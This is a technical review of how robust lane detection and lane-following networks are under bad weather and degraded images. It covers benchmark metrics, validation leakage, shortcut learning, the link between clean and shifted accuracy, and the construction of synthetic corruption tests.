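# Robustness of lane detection and lane-following networks under bad weather and degraded images

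## What lane detectors and lane-following networks do, and how they are scored

Lane detection means locating the lane markings on a road in the image from a forward-facing camera. Driver-assistance functions such as lane keeping and lane-departure warning depend on it, and automated driving systems use it to plan a path. Early systems used hand-written filters for edges and colours. Neural networks trained on labelled images have since replaced those filters in almost all research.

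A lane detector outputs the positions of the lane markings, and other software handles the steering. A lane-following network maps the image directly to a steering command, or to the point the vehicle should steer towards. Researchers score both mostly on clean data, meaning images from the same ordinary conditions as the training images. These clean scores are the baseline for measuring how much accuracy a network loses in fog, snow or blur, but they are easy to misread. For example, one standard accuracy measure can be 100% for a detector that places every marking 15 pixels from its true position.

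### From image to lane markings

A frame from a busy city road might show four lane markings, with a car covering part of the rightmost one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts lane detectors into five families, each of which turns such a frame into lines differently.

Segmentation networks classify every pixel. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced SCNN, a well-known example. It shrinks the frame to 800 by 288 pixels and outputs four probability maps, one per marking, plus a score for whether each marking exists. If a marking's score exceeds 0.5, the method finds the most probable position on every twentieth row and joins these positions with a smooth curve. Inside the network, each row and column of the feature maps passes information to its neighbour, so a visible stretch of paint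 can help locate a stretch hidden by a car.

A keypoint network outputs scattered points and then groups them into lanes. *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents GANet, which predicts an offset from each candidate point to the start of its lane. Points whose offsets lead to the same start form one lane.

Anchor networks start with a set of straight lines across the image and adjust the promising ones to fit the lanes. LaneATT, described in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020), keeps the 1,000 most useful of 2,782 such lines. For each line, it combines image features along the line with features from the other lines, which helps with hidden markings, and outputs a confidence score, a length and up to 72 sideways corrections. It then removes near-duplicates. *CLRNet* (2022) refined this method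 by locating lanes first with coarse features and then with fine ones. However, the confidence score reflects whether a lane is present more than whether the line fits it. *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of only 0.40 between confidence and fit.

Row-wise networks divide the image into a grid and, for each marking, select one cell per row. Ultra Fast Lane Detection (UFLD) works this way. Tabelini and colleagues measured its speed at about 320 images per second, compared with 250 for their own lightest model. Row-wise networks have trouble with lanes that run nearly horizontally across the image, because one row then crosses the same lane in several places.

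The fifth family outputs the parameters of a curve. PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial to each lane, so its output for our frame is four short lists of coefficients. It is fast and needs little post-processing, but a small error in a coefficient causes a position error that grows along the curve. It also tends to predict straight lanes, because sharp bends are rare in the training data.

### From image to steering

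A lane-following network processes the same frame in fewer steps. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 system whose tiny network steered a car on public roads. Modern lane-following networks start with NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes in full.

DAVE-2 has nine layers. The first normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then extract features by sliding small filters over the image. Three of them use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and two use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers reduce the result to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Its output is 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because *r* itself would be infinite on a straight road. A bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02, and a straight road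 gives 0.

The NVIDIA team collected about 72 hours of human driving and kept only the frames where the driver was staying in lane. Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's steering command and the driver's. Good drivers seldom drift, so this footage has almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. The team therefore added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views, each labelled with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

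On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. This figure measures the whole vehicle's performance, which depends on much besides the network's error on single images. The training footage included fog, snow and rain, but Bojarski and colleagues gave no separate score for each kind of weather. They listed improving robustness and finding ways to verify it as future work.

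A common later design, especially on small test vehicles, replaces DAVE-2's layers with a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. ResNet-18, a popular choice, has around 11 million parameters, more than forty times as many as DAVE-2. Developers usually start with a ResNet already trained to classify photographs and replace its classifying layer with one that outputs one or two numbers giving the image position of the lane centre some distance ahead. A simple geometric rule converts that point into a steering angle. This design is practical because a person can label an image with one click and check a prediction by drawing the point on the image, which isn't possible with 1/*r*.

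Unlike lane detectors, which can return no lanes, DAVE-2 and the plain point regressors always return a number. This difference affects every test in bad weather. When Bojarski and colleagues gave DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road, its first layers produced mostly noise, but the network has no output that means "no road".

### TuSimple and CULane

TuSimple, released for a 2017 competition, is one of the two datasets most used to score lane detectors. It has 6,408 labelled images of 1280×720 pixels: 3,268 for training, 358 for validation and 2,782 for testing. The images show American highways with two to four lanes, by day and in good weather.

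CULane, which Pan and colleagues published with SCNN, is about twenty times larger. Six vehicles recorded more than 55 hours of video on city streets, rural roads and highways in and around Beijing. The team extracted 133,235 frames of 1640×590 pixels and split them into 88,880 for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. Annotators marked up to four lane markings per frame, including markings hidden by vehicles or worn away if a person could infer them from context. The test set has nine categories: normal, crowded, dazzle (glare), shadow, no line, arrow, curve, crossroad and night. CULane is known to be difficult, and the eight categories other than normal make up 72.3% of its test set.

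The difficulty comes from traffic, light and missing paint, and hardly at all from weather. None of the nine categories covers rain, fog or snow. In *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a review of 20 datasets, Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann (2025) list only clear weather for both TuSimple and CULane. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HG-Lane*, likewise describe the great majority of the images as sunny daytime scenes. Gamerdinger and colleagues consider both datasets no longer suitable for lane-detection applications and prefer OpenLane and BDD100K, which include rain and fog. Researchers still use TuSimple and CULane, partly because all the comparison figures are for those two datasets.

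### What the metrics count

TuSimple's main metric works on points. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, a 2022 paper, calls the competition's accuracy and F1 the de facto standard for the field, and its supplement describes the label format: one point on each lane for every ten pixel rows. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one. With $C_i$ correct points and $S_i$ labelled points in image $i$,

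$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

This accuracy formula does not penalize predicted lanes that do not exist. Tabelini and colleagues measured 95.82% accuracy for a version of UFLD in which 19% of the predicted lanes were false, and 95.57% for a LaneATT model with under 4% false lanes. Accuracy alone would therefore favor the worse model. TuSimple's F1 score puts LaneATT well ahead, at 96.71 against 87.87, because it counts whole lanes, and a lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct.

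CULane's metric works on areas. It draws each predicted and each labelled lane as a band 30 pixels wide, pairs them off, and divides the area the two bands share by the area they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. A pair above the threshold is a true positive (TP), a prediction without a match is a false positive (FP), and a label without one is a false negative (FN). Then

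$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and F1@75 uses 0.75. Crossroad images contain no labelled lanes, so researchers report the number of false positives on them instead of an F1 score.

If a marking is vertical in the image and the detector places it *d* pixels too far right, the two 30-pixel-wide bands share 30 − *d* pixels on each row and together cover 30 + *d*. The IoU is therefore (30 − *d*)/(30 + *d*).

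| Sideways shift | TuSimple (20 pixels) | IoU | F1@50 | F1@75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | correct | 0.76 | found | found |
| 8 pixels | correct | 0.58 | found | missed |
| 15 pixels | correct | 0.33 | missed | missed |
| 25 pixels | wrong | 0.09 | missed | missed |

A predicted lane that is off by 15 pixels still gets perfect TuSimple accuracy, but under CULane's F1@50 it counts as both a missed lane and a false prediction. If the other three lanes in the frame are correct, the frame's F1@50 is 0.75.

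CULane's metric is sometimes more lenient than TuSimple's. Suppose a prediction is exact over the lower 80% of the lane but 40 pixels off over the top 20%, the most distant stretch of road. Only 80% of the points are correct, so the lane fails TuSimple's 85% rule. Its IoU is still 24/36, or 0.67, so it passes CULane's F1@50.

Both metrics are defined in pixels, and a pixel covers far more road in the distance than near the car. A 15-pixel error is 6 centimetres where a 3.7-metre lane spans 900 pixels of the image, but 1.1 metres where the lane spans only 50. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* made the related criticism that researchers had not adequately studied whether these scores are related to driving performance.

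For a lane-following network the target is a number, and the usual measures of regression apply. Let $y_i$ be the correct value for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the network's output, $\bar{y}$ the mean of the correct values and $n$ the number of images. The root-mean-square error and the coefficient of determination are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

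RMSE is in the same units as the target (pixels for a lane-centre point) and gives large errors extra weight. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always outputting the mean, and a negative value means they are worse than that. Within-tolerance accuracy is the share of images in which $|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$ is at most a limit $\tau$ that the tester chooses.

If a network places the lane centre 15 pixels too far right in every image, its RMSE is 15 pixels, and its within-tolerance accuracy is 0% with a 10-pixel limit and 100% with a 20-pixel limit. The same error gives an R² of 0.91 on a winding route where the correct position has a standard deviation of 50 pixels, but only 0.12 on a straight route where the standard deviation is 16 pixels. R² is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the route, as is within-tolerance accuracy without its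 limit.

### What counts as a good score on clean data

GFSR appears to have the highest CULane result in the recent literature. Wang and colleagues reported an F1@50 of 81.46 and an F1@75 of 65.01 for it in May 2026. *DiffusionLane* had reached an F1@50 of 81.32 in October 2025.

| CULane test category | SCNN (2017) | CLRNet (2022) | GFSR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, F1@50 | 71.60 | 80.47 | 81.46 |
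| All, F1@75 | 39.84 | 62.78 | 65.01 |
| Normal | 90.60 | 93.73 | 94.27 |
| Arrow | 84.10 | 90.62 | 90.50 |
| Shadow | 66.90 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| Crowded | 69.70 | 79.59 | 80.22 |
| Curve | 64.40 | 74.13 | 77.71 |
| Night | 66.10 | 75.37 | 76.55 |
| Dazzle | 58.50 | 75.30 | 75.99 |
| No line | 43.40 | 54.58 | 55.39 |
| Crossroad (false positives) | 1,990 | 1,155 | 880 |

A good detector scores about 80 overall and about 94 on normal frames, but even the best scores only 55 where the paint is missing. F1@50 has improved by one point since 2022. These figures are fairly repeatable. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reran a mid-sized LaneATT model on the full test set and got 76.58, close to the 76.68 published by Tabelini and colleagues. If a tester's clean score is several points below the published one, the set-up is a more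 likely cause than the network.

Scores on TuSimple have almost no room left to improve. The same 2026 paper reports an F1 of 97.49. SCNN had already reached 96.53% accuracy in 2017, although *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* (2022) notes that this was a competition entry trained with extra data. Tabelini and colleagues already considered the benchmark saturated in 2020 and attributed this to easy scenes and a permissive metric.

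A high score on TuSimple does not carry over to other roads, even when the images are not degraded. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) trained CLRerNet, a successor of CLRNet, on TuSimple and measured 96.17% accuracy there. The same trained network scored 65.00% on the paper's own road footage. Training on that footage instead raised the score to 86.78%, so the footage being harder explains only part of the drop.

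## Why validation on normal data misses failures in other conditions

CLRerNet's 96% score on TuSimple can be accurate even though the network scored only 65% on other road footage. Developers score a network on a held-out set of labelled images that they kept out of training. If those images come from the same roads, cameras and weather as the training images, the score estimates how well the network will do on more images of that kind. If none of them show fog, the score doesn't estimate how well it will do in fog. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantee from a held-out set as narrow, because it covers only new samples from exactly the training distribution.

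### Error as a sum over conditions

Let $p_c$ be the share of driving that takes place in condition $c$, and $e_c$ the network's average error in that condition. The error in use is then

$$E = \sum_c p_c\, e_c.$$

Validation on clean data estimates one term of this sum, the error in clear conditions. The same formula works for scores, as long as the score is an average over images. (CULane's F1 pools its lane counts over the whole test set, so it splits up this way only approximately.)

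Suppose a hypothetical lane detector scores 0.90 in clear weather, which makes up 97% of driving, and 0.50 in fog, which makes up the other 3%. A validation set with no fog would give an average score of 0.90, and one with the same share of fog as real driving would give 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.888. The difference of 0.012 is about as large as the gap between CLRNet and GFSR on CULane, and nobody could infer from it that the detector loses almost half its score in fog. Scoring the foggy images separately would help, but there may be very few of them. In a validation set the size of TuSimple's (358 images), 3% is about 11.

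The clean score of 0.90 is a good estimate of the average, 0.888, but failures in fog are not spread evenly over all driving. Suppose a detector misses the lane in 1% of frames. If the misses fall at random, ten in a row would practically never happen, and tracking software can bridge the single gaps. If the same 1% all fall in fog, 100 hours of driving include one full hour without a usable lane.

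The safety of someone driving in fog depends on $e_\text{fog}$, however rare fog is elsewhere. The share of driving in each condition also changes with place and season. In a valley where fog covers 30% of November driving, our hypothetical detector averages 0.78. To work out the average for any given route, a tester needs the score for each condition rather than only the overall average.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) borrows the term "hidden stratification" from medical imaging research to describe good averages that hide failures in rare groups. The effect appears in CULane, where GFSR scores 81 overall but 55 on images with missing lane paint. Reporting each category separately reveals this failure, but only because CULane contains such images.

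### Neighbouring video frames in training and validation

A validation score can be too high even as an estimate for clear weather. Validation usually relies on the assumption that the training and validation images are independent samples, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that almost identical images from one sequence break this assumption. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves 67 centimetres between frames. If developers split such footage at random, most validation frames have a near-copy in the training set. This overlap, called frame leakage, means the network can score well by memorising that stretch of road.

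Patil and colleagues measured how the way a dataset is split affects the validation score. They used VisDrone, a set of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos, to train YOLOv8n, a small object-detection model. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all object classes. With a random split, the detector scored 38.0 on validation images and 29.1 on the separate test set. They then kept each video whole and put videos that looked alike on the same side of the split. The validation score fell to 30.6, while the test score barely changed, at 29.2.

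The test images in their second dataset, of wheat fields, came from regions that were absent from training. The random split gave 80.0 on validation and 61.5 on the test, and the grouped split gave 70.0 and 62.5. Grouping therefore reduced the gap from 18.5 points to 7.5. The remaining gap is probably due mostly to the new regions, and no way of splitting the old data would have revealed it.

Splitting a video by time, with the first part for training and the rest for validation, can still inflate the validation score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. The network scored 17.65 decibels on random frames, 17.28 on later frames of the same scenes, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the inflation seen with random frames, because materials and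 lighting stay the same throughout a scene.

Leakage can be much worse when the camera never moves. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 0.672 to 0.261 after the researchers removed leakage between frames. They retrained the detector on the new split, so some of the drop may come from the different training images.

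Validation data for steering networks can also be too similar to the training data. The comma.ai dataset has 7.26 hours of driving in 11 videos, and an earlier project had taken random 5% chunks of every video for validation and testing. Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017) argued in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* that this makes steering prediction much easier, and held out two whole videos instead. They did not measure how much easier it was.

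Assigning whole videos to either training or validation does not always keep the two sets separate, because cars return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) studied networks that draw a local map of the road from camera or lidar data. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, over 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. When the researchers retrained the networks on some locations and tested them on others, some networks lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP). Some earlier conclusions about which designs work best also changed.

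For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at a carmaker whose products include lane recognition. The practitioners knew about leakage, but they usually detected it through general reasoning or suspicious results, and seldom with a dedicated tool.

Leakage can also distort scores for bad weather. If a dataset includes only one foggy drive, a random split puts some of its frames in training and some in validation, so the resulting "fog score" mostly measures how well the network has memorized that drive. Before interpreting any score, a tester should ask how the developers split the data.

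### Shortcuts that work only in normal images

Even if the training and validation data are split perfectly, the network may have learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and the location. The network gets nearly everything right on new images with the same arrangement. When the objects were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to classify by location. No test on images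 with the original arrangement could have shown this, because all three rules give the same answers there.

Shortcuts turn up in real applications as well. Some networks recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and used the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions.

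Clear-weather road images also contain many cues that a network could use instead of the lane markings. The markings are in roughly the same part of every image and run parallel to the kerb, the guard rail and the vehicle ahead. A lane-following network could steer by the contrast between dark asphalt and a bright verge, in which case it would do well in validation but fail once snow covered both. This example is hypothetical, and a tester can only check whether a particular network behaves this way by using images in which the other cue no longer predicts where the markings are.

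A network's design partly determines which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, unlike the fully connected one in their experiment, could not have used location to tell stars from moons. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably remove shortcuts, because a dataset with ten times as many sunny highway images still has the same kerbs and guard rails next to the same markings.

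### Networks with equal clean scores can differ in bad conditions

Two networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data can't be the whole explanation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with equally good held-out scores. The clean images don't determine which of these networks training produces, so the result depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

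Their main vision experiment used ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 common in lane-following networks, changing only the random seed. They also retrained 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network already trained on another huge image collection. They then tested both groups on ImageNet test images corrupted at the highest severity level.

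| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |

The 50 ResNets have nearly identical scores on clean images, but their scores on pixelated ones are about 22 times as spread out. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of the 50 is about half a point on clean images and 11 points on pixelated ones. The clean score doesn't help identify the models that do well on corrupted images, because the confidence intervals for its correlation with each corrupted score all include zero. BiT is far more accurate than the ResNets on corrupted images, but its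 copies also differ more there than on clean images.

A change of camera can have a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease, and these again differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type that was missing from the training data.

For lane networks, this means a robustness result applies to one set of trained weights. A team that retrains its network, even with the same code and images, can't assume the new version handles blur as well as the old one. How much robustness varies between training runs depends on the condition, and the spread for brightness was small.

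### How well clean scores predict shifted scores

There is strong evidence that scores on normal data still help predict performance in other conditions, at least for ranking networks.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, that were meant to be as similar as possible to the old ones. For the new ImageNet set of 10,000 images, they drew candidates from the same photo-sharing site and period as the original, and had paid workers select the valid images with nearly the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

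Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. Let $L_S$ be the error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ the error on the new one, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the errors on the full distributions behind them. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last part is chance, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. The first part is overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years. If that were the cause, newer networks, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. For ImageNet, the relationship was close to

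$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

so networks with 80% and 70% on the old set would get about 69% and 57% on the new one. The order of the networks barely changed.

That leaves the middle part, a difference between the distributions, and a follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Each candidate image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. When Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies of the original dataset, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. It was 3.2 points lower when they used only images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher when they used the most frequently selected images. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool. A detail of image selection can therefore shift accuracy by about 14 points, so a lower score on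 a newly collected set of foggy images is weak evidence about the effect of fog unless there is also a clear-weather score from the same source.

To test how far the regular pattern extends, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted accuracy under shifted conditions against clean accuracy. On a suitable scale, the points often formed an almost perfect line, with an R² of 0.996 for the new ImageNet test set and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog. Training for longer, or on more clean images, moved a model along the line but not above it. In such cases, more clean data improves accuracy in fog, but that accuracy still falls short of clean accuracy by the amount the line predicts.

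The scale they used is the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For a simplified case with two classes, normally distributed data and linear classifiers, they proved that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the classes, and $\gamma$ the factor by which it changes the spread within each class. Suppose a shift halves the distance and leaves the spread alone. A classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy (two standard deviations) falls to 84.1% (one), and a classifier with 84.1% falls to 69.1% (half of one). Anyone choosing between the two on clean scores picks the right one, but expects far too much of it.

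The line disappears for some shifts. In the simplified case, it requires a shift that may change the size of the variation in the data but not its shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes the shape because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, including those in which clean images hardly vary. For CIFAR-10 images with this noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues made the noise vary in the same way as the images. The worst case was a dataset of tissue samples, with models tested on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on those samples.

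These lines are consistent with the results from D'Amour's 50 networks. A line is clear when the models range from poor to excellent, but someone choosing a lane detector usually compares a few good ones. Their clean scores on CULane may be within a point of each other, and when scores are that close, random differences between networks can easily outweigh the trend.

### Recent limits on the correlation

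Studies from 2026 found more cases in which scores on clean images were a poor guide to performance on degraded ones. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested networks that read handwritten Tamil characters. Three common designs, ConvNeXt, RegNet and ShuffleNet, had accuracies of 97.8%, 97.7% and 97.3% on clean images. With the same Gaussian noise added, they scored 97.8%, 68.4% and 11.2%. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested 26 models that count people in crowds. The model with the lowest error on clean images also had the lowest error on corrupted images in only one of four datasets.

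*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest of these studies to lane following. It compared 11 driving models, most of which build on a large vision-language model and plan the vehicle's path for the next four seconds. Under synthetic snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order than on clean images, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some reversals are unsurprising because the leading models were nearly tied on clean images, but others were large. Halving the brightness of the images lowered AutoVLA from 89.5 to 80.4 on a 100-point driving score, while OneVL, which had been half a point behind, fell only to 88.2.

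Accuracy on clean data can even be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this, and that shortcut features can too. Lane datasets contain some noise because annotators have to guess where hidden markings run. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that try to predict a network's performance on shifted data. They failed where groups within the data carried strong misleading correlations and worked much better on groups without them. Shortcuts can therefore make both clean accuracy and the methods meant to improve on it unreliable guides to performance on shifted data.

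### Object detectors trained only on clear days

The most direct recent test with driving images covers vehicle and pedestrian detection, not lane detection. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them, without adaptation, on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

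| Detector | Clear | Average of the four conditions | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.19 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The detectors rank in nearly the same order here as in clear weather. Of the ten pairs, only YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN change places. However, every detector loses at least half its clear-weather score at night. These results suggest that clean scores rank detectors correctly but overstate their performance in other conditions. The support is only modest because there are five detectors, and one is far weaker than the rest.

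The very small drop reported for fog may understate the harm fog does. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, with different roads and cameras, so the drop mixes the effect of fog with the effect of changing the dataset. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), which suggests that ACDC's foggy scenes are easier in some other respect. The table does not show this gain because the formula that Mahin and colleagues used records every gain as a drop of zero.

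The average over object types also hides differences between them. In fog, YOLO11m's score fell by 10% for people but rose for trucks and buses. At night, its score for trucks fell by 91%. The results for buses in fog and trucks at night are weak evidence because they are based on only 23 buses and 22 trucks.

Testing on clear-weather images from ACDC's own roads would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of changing datasets. Synthetic corruption makes this comparison easy, because a tester can add fog to the same images used for the clean score. The roads, camera and labels stay the same, so only the fog can explain a drop in the score. However, synthetic fog may not predict the effect of real fog.

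## Making the degraded test images

A test with artificial fog is informative about real driving only if the fog hides lane markings the way real fog does. Researchers commonly make degraded images in four ways. Pixel formulas change brightness values without using information about the scene. Depth-based weather models also use the distance to each point. Simulators draw the whole road, and generative models redraw a real photograph as it might look in other weather.

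### ImageNet-C, the template for corruption tests

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design many later tests follow. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 degraded versions of every image. The corruptions are not adversarial, because they are not optimized against a particular network.

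The final version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), discourages training on the corruptions and asks researchers who do so to state this clearly. A network trained on one fog formula may do well on other images made with it but still fail in other fog. For tuning, ImageNet-C provides four extra corruptions, one for each group.

### Noise, blur and fog as pixel formulas

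Let $I(x)$ be the brightness of pixel $x$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel and cuts off values outside the scale:

$$I'(x) = \text{clip}\big(I(x) + \varepsilon_x,\ 0,\ 1\big), \qquad \varepsilon_x \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

In YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, σ for full-sized images rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5, or from 20 to 97 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise at level 5 is therefore almost as strong as the contrast of a marking 120 grey levels brighter than the road. A person can still see the marking because independent noise averages out along the line.

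Motion blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours in one direction. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use the simplest version, a plain horizontal average:

$$I'(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W_k} I(x+i,\,y),$$

where $W_k$ is a window of $k$ pixels centred on the pixel, and $k$ varies from 15 to 34. Suppose our 120-level marking is vertical in the image and 6 pixels wide. With $k = 15$ its contrast falls to 120 × 6/15 = 48 levels, and with $k = 30$ to 24.

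The direction of motion blur strongly affects how much it damages lane markings. On a straight road, forward motion moves each point of a marking along the marking itself, so the blur smears the line lengthwise and leaves its edges fairly sharp. Sideways blur, from turning or a shaking camera, does much more damage. ImageNet-C's blur has a random angle. In YAMLE's copy of it, a comment describes the starting direction as horizontal, but the code fills a column of the averaging window instead of a row, so the streaks run within 45 degrees of vertical. The result is a milder test of lane markings than the comment suggests, which a tester would only notice by looking at the images.

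ImageNet-C's fog uses a random cloud pattern $P$, with values from 0 to 1:

$$I' = (I + cP)\,\frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $m$ is the brightest value in the image and $c$ sets the strength. The second factor brings the result back into range, and it also reduces contrast. If the image contains pure white ($m = 1$), the factor is 0.40 at level 1 ($c = 1.5$) and 0.25 at level 5 ($c = 3$). Our marking keeps 48 and 30 levels of contrast respectively, wherever it is in the scene, apart from the patchiness of the cloud. Levels 3 and 4 have the same $c$ and differ only in the cloud's texture.

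Pixel formulas take little computation, and a tester can repeat them exactly and set their strength to any value. Their effect depends on image size, however. The longest motion-blur window in YAMLE's code is 41 pixels, which is 18% of the width of a 224-pixel image but 2.5% of the width of a CULane frame. Noise also weakens if the network shrinks the image afterwards. SCNN reduces CULane's 1640-pixel width to 800, and if the resizing averages about four pixels into one, it halves the noise. The tester therefore has to report the resolution at which they added the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that results on corrupted 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones, so very small images are a poor substitute.

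These formulas also do not depend on what is in the picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that the common corruptions were not designed for lane detection and leave out environmental illusions, such as a shadow that resembles a marking.

### PerturbationDrive's catalogue for driving

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) reviewed the literature to find out which corruptions make sense for driving. Their search returned 2,943 papers, which they ranked by citations and date. They worked down the list until ten studies in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of image change from 20 sources, in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes, drawn patterns, colour changes and generative models.

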